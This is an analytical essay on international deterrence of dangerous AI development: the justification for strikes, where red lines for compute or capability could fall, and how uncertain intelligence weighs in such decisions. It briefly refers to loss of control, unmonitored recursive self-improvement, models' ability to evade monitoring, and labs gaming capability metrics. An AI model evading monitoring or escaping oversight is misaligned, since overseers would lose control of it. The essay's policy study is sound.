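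The comparison also has to include the alternatives, as it does under the legal requirement of necessity. Suppose talks would remove 40% of a 1% risk without killing anyone, while a strike would remove 50%. The strike would then save only 100,000 more expected lives than the talks, and it would cause 500,200 expected deaths.

One objection to harm-based proportionality is that a large enough imagined harm would justify anything. In the example, a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths does not justify a strike. But if the feared catastrophe is the death of all eight billion people, a chance of about one in 16,000 is enough to justify a strike that removes the whole risk. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a similar point in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calling this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball" after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules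 as they go. He argues that if we may imagine any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. He adds that racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

The objection is strong, but enormous stakes also magnify the harm a strike could do if it went wrong. If bombing drove the project into hiding and raised the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would add 800,000 expected deaths. This is a realistic worry, since Iraq's nuclear program grew after the Osirak strike. Someone who fears extinction should therefore care most about whether a strike would reduce the risk at all, which doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe.

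Another objection is that every rival could claim the same right to strike. Suppose two states each see a 1.5% risk in the other's project, and each could remove half of it. Each would expect its strike to save 750,000 lives and cause 500,200 deaths, so each would feel entitled to attack. But if an exchange of strikes raised the chance of war to 5%, the two attacks would cause about 2.5 million expected deaths and prevent at most 1.5 million. This example illustrates Luban's objection. A single strike might still be right, but the example is a good reason to reject a rule that lets each state judge its own case.

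A threat can also look justified when the strike would not be. In the earlier example of a 0.1% risk, if a threat works nine times in ten, the government would have to strike only one time in ten. Expected deaths from striking would fall to about 50,000, while the threat and the occasional strike together would avert 100,000. Gregory Kavka described a similar paradox in nuclear deterrence in 1978, in which it may be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. But if the threat failed, the government would face the original choice between averting 100,000 expected deaths and causing 500,200. A decent government should then back down, and a rival that understood this would have little reason to believe the threat.

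### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

Something would have to cause the 100 million deaths in the example. One possibility is that a rival would use AGI to conquer or destroy other great powers, but Fearon, who includes superintelligence in "AGI", thinks this fear is exaggerated.

Fearon begins with North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Now it is quite secure against invasion because it could destroy some of an attacker's cities without first defeating the attacker's army. The attacker's greater wealth and better conventional weapons do not remove that danger, so a country with AGI would need either to destroy a nuclear rival's weapons before the rival could use them or to build a nearly perfect defense.

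A disarming strike would have to find and destroy a rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed without a realistic test beforehand, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could add decoys or choose its movements by coin toss, which no intelligence can predict without information about the toss. Cyberattacks might disable the rival's command systems, but probably only for a while.

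Missile defense is no easier. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, overwhelm the defense with decoys, or smuggle bombs into the country as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon accepts that mind control capable of taking over a rival's leaders would defeat his argument, but he considers it fanciful.

If Fearon is right, a state should expect much less harm from a rival's lead. Suppose the 1% risk in the example consists of a 0.8% chance of conquest and a 0.2% chance of lost control. If his argument lowers the estimated chance of conquest to 0.1%, the total risk falls to 0.3%. A strike would then avert at most 300,000 expected deaths and still cause 500,200.

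Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even with a weaker army. A nuclear-armed government whose own territory had just been attacked would probably bid high, so 1% might be too low an estimate of the chance that striking it would lead to war.

Delaney takes the danger of unrivaled dominance more seriously. Fearon's reasoning is strongest against claims about conquest, but a country could lose a great deal without being conquered. He accepts, for example, that AGI-enhanced targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Listing the countermeasures people have thought of so far is also an uncomfortable way to judge a technology's limits. But the possibility that Fearon has overlooked something is not enough to justify a state in killing people.

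Fearon worries more about terrorists using AGI to make biological weapons, and about propaganda that destroys public trust. Bombing a rival government's data center would be a poor remedy for either. He thinks the United States and China may share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists.

He says he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security, so his argument does not address the fear of losing control of AI. A government with that fear may have companies of its own that are running the same risk. Destroying a rival's project would remove only part of the danger, and could leave the remaining developers with less competition. A coalition that had stopped its own large training runs would have a much stronger case that force was necessary.

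## Where could a red line for computing be drawn?

Even a government sure it could justify a strike would have to tell its rival what not to do. A red line for uranium can be set at an enrichment level, such as a percentage, but the candidates for computing include the number of operations in a training run, the size of a data center, the automation of AI research, what a finished model can do, and whether anyone uses it for war.

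A usable red line has to be visible to both sides, so that the threatener knows when the rival has crossed it and the rival knows how to avoid crossing it. It should also be hard to approach in small steps, because no single small step will look worth a war. Finally, crossing it has to be closely linked to the danger. Otherwise the rival can reach the feared result without crossing the line, or be bombed for doing something harmless.

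*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. It argues that MAIM's main flaw is that its red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. This is partly because the requirements conflict. A building is easy to photograph but its size reveals little about the danger, while a model's capabilities are a much better indicator of danger but satellites can't see them.

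### Counting operations

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an obvious candidate because it is a single number that a developer can work out in advance. Lawmakers already use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26.

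A line like this weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of 10^26 / *g*^*t* operations can do what used to take 10^26. If *g* is 3, that is 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. The table shows what such a run would need if it lasted 90 days. It assumes chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly an Nvidia H100 at 40% of its peak speed, and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

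| Years after the line is set | Matching run (operations) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |

The real rate is uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year, with a wide range of 5 to 14 months. After two years, the matching run would need about 3.0 × 10^25 operations at the slow end of that range and 3.6 × 10^24 at the fast end. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on one capability scale and found a higher rate, though one broadly consistent with earlier work. A threefold drop each year is therefore,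 if anything, probably a little low.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, counting later training. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. Even so, a line at 10^26 would not have covered several of the year's leading models.

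Nesov's estimates also show that "operation" is ambiguous. Chips can calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second, so whoever draws the line has to specify which kind counts.

Yudkowsky's falling cap would keep the line matched to the danger, but each year the threat would apply to smaller and more ordinary projects. In the table, the threatener at first polices a 45-megawatt site and, three years later, a project small enough to fit in a rented corner of a data center.

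Counting only the first stage of training would miss much of what now makes models capable. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, and developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. The finished model may also reason at length before it answers. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI relied too heavily on the scale of pretraining. The warning was sound, but Caputo also cited evidence that progress in pretraining might be stalling, which now looks wrong because OpenAI's pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capability began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

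A rule can count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward the total, as California's does. Counting the compute used to run a model is harder, because the same chips serve customers and the total keeps growing for as long as the model is in use. Epoch AI calls compute an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, but thinks compute rules still have advantages that many alternatives lack.

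Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Chips in an ordinary run exchange results after every step, so it helps to keep them close together. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining their changes. In tests on small models, eight groups did as well as a fully connected cluster while communicating 500 times less. If this works for frontier models, a developer could split a forbidden run among ten unremarkable data centers.

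Splitting a training run over time may be easier still. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models instead of always starting from scratch. A company could exceed a total of 10^26 operations through a series of small updates.

### Measuring buildings

A limit on a data center's size or power doesn't require counting operations, and outsiders can check it fairly well from satellite images. But power limits how fast a site computes and reveals little about what it computes. A one-gigawatt campus filled with the chips in the table could do 10^26 operations in about four days and be used to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle would already violate a one-gigawatt limit, so enforcing that limit would be compellence from the start. A higher limit could still deter, but companies could build several campuses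 just below it.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, compute and data centers are poor measures of progress on their own. New algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. Arnold's example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because it cost far less and needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track all of these factors, along with talent and energy. That would probably improve their estimates, but a rival would struggle to recognize a red line based on a dozen indicators.

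In its essay, MIRI proposes moving the line earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in data centers. This would be much easier to monitor and would leave more time to respond. MIRI accepts that it would also delay some of AI's benefits, because its aim is to forestall advanced AI altogether. A government that wants to keep commercial AI could not accept that delay so easily. An earlier line also worsens the mismatch between the act and the response, since merely filling a warehouse with computers might trigger the bombing.

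### When AI does the research

Hendrycks and Khoja would rather draw the line at an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. That line is much closer to what governments fear. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also singles out recursive self-improvement without human oversight as something to avoid.

The weakness is in words like "fully" and "without". AI already helps with AI research, and MIRI's essay expects the help to grow smoothly, so that a developer can approach the line in slices too thin to justify a response. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

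- twice as fast at 50%
- 10 times as fast at 90%
- 100 times as fast at 99%

The formula overstates the acceleration, because experiments still need chips and time. But a company at 99% could truthfully say that people were still involved, even though most of the acceleration would already have happened.

Recursion is also a very late place to draw the line. The essay raises the concern of a short "breakout" distance, meaning little time between acceptable use, such as AI that writes software, and a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. Arnold doubts that espionage and verification could keep up with a breakthrough that took days or hours. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so both sides are guessing about the speed, and the case for a threat should not assume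 a slow one.

A red line for computing would also be hard to observe. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An analyst in Beijing could not check this from satellite images, because the building would look the same on day 13 and day 15.

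### Measuring what a model can do

A red line based on measured capability has the advantage of specifying the danger directly. Hendrycks and colleagues list sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. But developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, as MIRI's essay points out, so a company could cross the line by accident. A model can also improve after testing if someone trains it further or gives it better tools, so a company that obeyed in good faith could still alarm its rivals six months later.

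In late 2026, the leading American AI companies began arguing in public about how to measure capability for a shared limit. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, even though doing so helps competitors.

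Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". But the proposal does not state where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits.

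Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcoming the idea and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but listing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes them with Kaplan's figures.

The first drawback is that loss does not reflect capability gained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's general capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. A later reasoning model, o3, scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

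Kaplan also thinks a lab could adjust its training so that the measured loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. If Kaplan is right, such a limit could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

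OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not sure of, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

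Scores are also hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, they depend on the training data and on how text is cut into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so its perplexity per token tends to be higher even if it predicts the text equally well overall. Testers can correct for this by scoring per character on an agreed text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data. Even perfectly comparable scores would be only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

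Kaplan would keep loss but add three measures: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the work on new models. Using several measures would probably make a better policy for companies that share their data, but it would make a worse red line for hostile governments, because one measure may be over its limit while the others are not.

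Pachocki and Kaplan were also working under easy conditions, since each had access to the models, wanted some kind of limit, and faced no threat of attack. A Chinese official trying to enforce a perplexity line on OpenAI would have to rely on OpenAI to report the score, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to report a worse score than the true one.

### Waiting for military use

A red line at military use would be the easiest to defend, because a state responding to an actual attack would have the law largely on its side. But if the fear is that one country will become impossible to resist, waiting until it uses its AI in war could be fatal. The United States and China already use some AI for military purposes, so the line would also have to separate tolerable uses from intolerable ones, probably inside secret programs.

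*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why arms control works for some dual-use technologies and fails for others. It considers how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how closely the technology is integrated with the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. A little monitoring is enough when the uses are easy to tell apart. When they are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely, which a state can tolerate if the technology is isolated enough that the inspectors will learn little else. Control is likely to fail when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is closely integrated, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose secrets the state needs for its security.

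It is hard to tell by looking at a building whether the uranium enrichment inside is civilian or military, but enrichment happens in a few special plants, so inspectors can visit those without inspecting the whole economy. AI computing is both hard to classify and spread across the economy, since banks and armies can share models and cloud services. Vaynman and Volpe wrote about agreements, but a threat requires much of the same information, because the state making it has to know whether its rival has complied.

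A state could instead spy on its rival, but Arnold points out that an agent who gets close enough to learn how near the rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. The spying state would also have to watch many laboratories and sites, and the watched state would have good reason to release false information that understated its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja consider early work on AI-assisted inspection promising. Such inspection might ease Vaynman and Volpe's problem if it could settle one question without revealing everything else. Arnold objects that the tools might not arrive until after AI has passed the dangerous thresholds.

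### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines announced in advance. They cite the American threat of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. The threat does not specify how destructive the attack must be, yet no rival seems eager to test it. Laws also constrain people with imprecise words like "reasonable". They say tax law is unusual in avoiding such words, and particularly fragile. Yudkowsky, by contrast, used tax law as his model because people can see exactly how to obey it.

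Kaplan's point about gaming supports Hendrycks and Khoja, since a developer who is given a precise number knows exactly what to evade. The cyberattack example supports them less. Ordinary business doesn't involve blacking out an American city, so a rival can stay far from that line without knowing exactly where it is. But AI companies work near any plausible line every day, and if the line is vague, they will probably assume they are on the right side of it. Courts can also settle what "reasonable" means in a vague law, whereas between two nuclear powers, the one making the threat would decide what the line means.

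Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work. They want governments to begin with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks. If talks fail, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". A rival might learn more from a small cyberattack than from a speech. But MAIM's early steps include covert sabotage. If a company blames its own engineers for a failed run, it has received no message. Even if it suspects sabotage, it still has to guess which of its activities provoked the attack. In the tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

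Hendrycks and colleagues also answer that MAIM would bring inspections, which could then support earlier and more precise lines. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand those inspections. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular, because a state that needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line cannot get them by threatening to punish a crossing, as the threat would not be credible. The state could instead threaten ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, but the essay calls this blackmail, which states have reason to resist. The circularity objection is weaker than the essay suggests, since espionage might reveal enough to make the first threat credible. The first line would then have to depend on what spies and satellites can already see, which is mostly buildings, chips and electricity.

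## How certain must a state be that a training run is dangerous?

An analyst can use a data center's location, power supply and chip purchases to estimate the most computing the site could do in a month. The analyst still would not know whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, how capable the model would be, or what its owner wanted it for.

The owner's purpose is especially hard to discover because it may not exist yet. A company might train a model for general sale, and a year later its government might decide to use it against a rival. A spy inside the company during training would have found no such plan.

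In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps contrasts nuclear forces, which outsiders can count, with AI, where most of the progress lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, similarly contrasts nuclear weapons, which leave radiological traces, with AGI, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise that many harmless businesses also need.

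A government considering a strike therefore has to use what it can see to estimate the probability that the run is dangerous. Warning signs raise that probability, but often by less than people expect.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose 1 large training run in 20 is dangerous, and a warning sign, such as an abrupt ban on staff publishing their research, appears in 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of ordinary ones. A run with this sign is then only about 30% likely to be dangerous. Of 1,000 runs, 40 dangerous ones and 95 ordinary ones would show the sign.

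Suppose 50 of 1,000 training runs are dangerous, and 40 of those show a warning sign. If 95 of the 950 ordinary runs also show it, then only 40 of the 135 flagged runs are dangerous, or about 30%. False alarms outnumber correct ones because ordinary runs are so much more common.

A second sign, equally good and independent of the first, would appear in 32 of the 40 dangerous runs and in 9 or 10 of the 95 ordinary ones. A run with both signs has about a 77% chance of being dangerous. By Bayes' rule, each independent sign multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of its frequency in dangerous runs to its frequency in ordinary runs, which is 8 here. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 8 to 19 after one sign, and reach 64 to 19 after two.

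The result depends heavily on how common dangerous runs are to begin with.

| Share of runs that are dangerous | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 67% | 94% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Doctors can try a test on patients with a confirmed illness, but intelligence agencies have no such sample of dangerous training runs, so the 80% would also be a guess.

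The 10% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. In an AI Frontiers essay, Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. A false alarm also becomes more likely the longer a project is watched. If an ordinary project has a 10% chance of showing the sign in any one month, and the months are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in a year is 72%.

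Even a correctly identified dangerous model might never harm anyone abroad. If a third of such models would cause such harm, a run with one sign has about a 10% chance of causing the feared loss. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a strike becomes worthwhile at about that probability, so a small error in any of these guesses could change the decision.

The second sign adds this much certainty only if it is independent of the first, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Signs that share a source are not independent. A large power contract, a big order for transformers and a hot roof all follow from the site being large, so seeing all three is little better than seeing one. Similarly, if two reports trace back to the same engineer and the engineer is lying, both are wrong.

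Suppose that half the time the second sign repeats the first, and otherwise it is independent. Among runs that showed the first sign, the second will appear in 90% of the dangerous ones and 55% of the ordinary ones. Seeing it raises the probability that a run is dangerous from 30% to only 41%, instead of the 77% it would reach if the signs were fully independent. If the second sign always repeats the first, the probability stays at 30%.

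### Three decisions on uncertain intelligence

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. Two weeks earlier al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. The main physical evidence against the plant was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected nearby the previous December. The sample contained a trace of EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The CIA also believed that Osama bin Laden had financial ties to the plant. James Risen of the New York Times later reported that a CIA paper written the month before the strike had recommended collecting more soil.

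American officials said after the strike that they knew of no commercial products from the plant, though it was a major supplier of medicines. They also learned that a Saudi businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it that March, after the CIA took its sample. A chemist hired by Idris's lawyers found no EMPTA at the site. The United States froze Idris's assets, then released them in 1999 when he sued. Some of the officials involved still defend the decision, but the 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The strike killed a night watchman and deprived Sudan of a source of medicine. Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths that may have followed.

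In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the White House photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a nuclear reactor and that North Korea had helped Syria. But they found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel and no work on a warhead, so they had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies said it was a weapons program. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it, while keeping military force as an option.

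Israel bombed the building on September 6. Syria denied that it had been a reactor and cleared the site, but in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been one. In 2025 the IAEA reported finding processed uranium at one of three other sites it suspected were connected. No one has yet proven that Syria had a full weapons program. The intelligence agencies were right about what the building was, and their doubt about its purpose was reasonable given their evidence. That doubt would be much greater for a data center, because a building full of AI chips has far more innocent uses than a reactor with no power lines.

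American intelligence agencies were confident but wrong about Iraq's weapons. In an October 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, though the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear program. UN inspectors returned that November. By early March 2003 they had found no stockpiles and no evidence of a revived nuclear program, but they had not finished their work. The United States and its allies invaded on March 20. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterward, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The invasion and the violence that followed it killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

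In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb explained how the agencies went wrong. Several of its findings concern signs that were not independent. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence was questioning him, and American analysts had not been able to examine him properly. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him. He later admitted he had made the story up. The commission also noted that some of the apparent increase in activity at suspected chemical weapons sites may have come from taking more satellite photographs of them.

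These are a few famous cases, so they do not show how often intelligence is wrong. Governments also did not always act because of the evidence, since some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years. But all of the cases involved physical facilities of a kind that analysts had studied for decades. Analysts looking for a dangerous training run would have less experience to draw on, and the data center running it may be physically identical to harmless ones.

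### The cost of waiting and the cost of error

In 2007, Bush and Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had much the same intelligence about a reactor in Syria, but Olmert bombed it and Bush chose not to. Israel was closer to the danger and thought time was short, because bombing a reactor after it starts up can spread radioactive material. Bush had already invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. How certain a state must be depends on what it expects to lose by waiting and by being wrong.

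In the example, a government that immediately strikes all 135 flagged runs hits 95 ordinary ones. If it waits for the second independent sign and strikes only the runs that show it, it hits 9 or 10 ordinary runs but misses 8 dangerous ones. Waiting avoids about 11 needless strikes for each dangerous run missed. If a quarter of the dangerous runs finish before the second sign could appear, the government misses 16, and waiting avoids about 5 needless strikes for each one missed.

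Somebody who expects a missed run to end in human extinction will think 5 or 11 needless strikes are a small harm by comparison. But the country doing the training can retaliate, and any strike on it, needless or not, could start a nuclear war. That risk makes waiting look better, at least until the danger is close.

Arnold fears that each side would feel forced to attack first. If the United States thinks China is about to attack because China believes an American breakthrough is near, the United States has a reason to attack first, and China can work this out too. This reasoning is strongest when attacking first would protect the attacker. Bombing a data center does not remove the other side's missiles, so the pressure to attack first is probably weaker than in a crisis where each side fears a disarming nuclear strike.

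Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI exists, rather than the moment it arrives. States in this "pre-AGI zone" do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them, so they assume the worst. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that moving to AGI quickly and fairly openly could be safer than a long, secretive approach, especially since AGI might help leaders forecast how a crisis would unfold.

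Kreps's account of the problem is more convincing than the proposed solution. Kreps assumes enough transparency for governments to follow benchmark results and the scale of training. Without that transparency, a faster race shortens the ambiguous period but also leaves less time for a second sign to appear. In the same volume from Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety. The two also disagree about how long the ambiguity will last. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

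Better information would stop a government from bombing a harmless project by mistake, but it would not prevent every attack. A government might attack because it had become certain that its rival was months from a decisive lead. Kreps's argument therefore applies better to wars of miscalculation than to deliberate preventive wars.

A state can also make waiting less risky. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to build defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. If failing to stop a dangerous run would be a serious setback instead of a permanent defeat, officials can wait for better evidence before acting.

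### Deciding on the evidence in advance

Stokes urges agencies to settle in advance what intelligence would justify a strike. This makes sense because people in a crisis tend to adjust the standard to fit the evidence they have. His report for CNAS recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Inputs such as chips are much easier to observe, so agencies that are short of time may treat them as a substitute for performance.

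A useful standard would have to specify how much independent evidence officials need and who may act once the standard is met. It would also have to require officials to judge separately what a project is and what it is for, as they did for Syria. The base rate would still be missing, however, and a written standard can make a guess look more solid than it is. Officials would then have to decide whether to publish the standard. Publishing it would help a rival avoid crossing it by accident, but would also show a dishonest rival which signs to hide.

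RAND has tested how officials might handle this kind of evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise in which participants advised the president. They first received intelligence that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

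Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. But their recommendations also depended on what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues ran the exercise only six times, and it did not test a decision to bomb anything. Still, it is worrying that the people most inclined to act would also have had the least time to check the evidence.

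### Could the target prove its innocence?

The owner of a suspected data center could let inspectors in or give them records of how its chips had been used. Kreps suggests compute tracking, hardware audits and measurements of energy use as ways for states to show restraint without very intrusive inspection. These could help establish how much computing a site had done. Showing what a model was for would require a closer look at its training, and inspecting one site can't prove that the same company isn't training something else elsewhere.

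An owner's response to an offer of inspection would be informative even before the inspectors found anything. Suppose 95% of the owners of dangerous runs would refuse, and so would 60% of the owners of ordinary ones. Of the 135 flagged runs, the owners of 38 dangerous and 57 ordinary ones would refuse. Refusal would raise the probability of danger only from 30% to 40%, because so many owners of ordinary runs would also refuse. The owners of two dangerous and 38 ordinary runs would accept, so acceptance would lower the probability to 5%.

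Innocent owners may refuse inspection to protect commercial and military secrets. Kreps describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may fall behind, and thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. A government may also want to hide its weakness from a rival. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

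Cooperating with inspectors may not be enough to prevent an attack. Iraq let inspectors back in, and they had found no forbidden stockpiles by the time the invasion began. Some American officials took their failure to find any as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. If a threatening state reasons this way, inspections that find nothing cannot lower its estimate of the danger, and the target has little to gain by allowing them.

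## How does the threatened state answer, and who takes its side?

If inspections cannot clear a suspected data center, the host government can still appeal to others' sense of fairness. It can truthfully say that it has attacked nobody and that its rival is talking about air strikes because of what a company is computing. That argument is much easier to understand than one about decisive strategic advantage.

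Three audiences matter most. The target's own public affects how much support its leaders would lose by giving way. The threatener's allies provide bases and airspace. In the case of AI, the Netherlands and Japan also supply chip-making machines, and American controls on chip exports to China would be much weaker without their help. Undecided states have votes at the United Nations and can choose whose AI to buy.

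In the earlier model, the target stops if *q* × *H* is greater than *B*. Suppose that giving way to a public threat also lowers the standing of the target's leaders at home by *A*. The target then stops only if *q* × *H* is greater than *B* + *A*. With *H* at 10, *B* at 3 and *A* at 3, the *q* needed to make the target stop rises from 30% to 60%.

But going public makes the threat more believable. In the earlier example, a penalty of 2 for backing down lowered the *p* at which the threatener would strike from 10% to 6%. If the target thinks *p* is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12.5%, *q* rises from 20% to 52%. That would have been enough to stop the project if *A* were zero. With *A* at 3, the target carries on and now expects a 52% chance of being attacked. A private threat would spare the target's leaders *A*, but it would also make bluffing easier.

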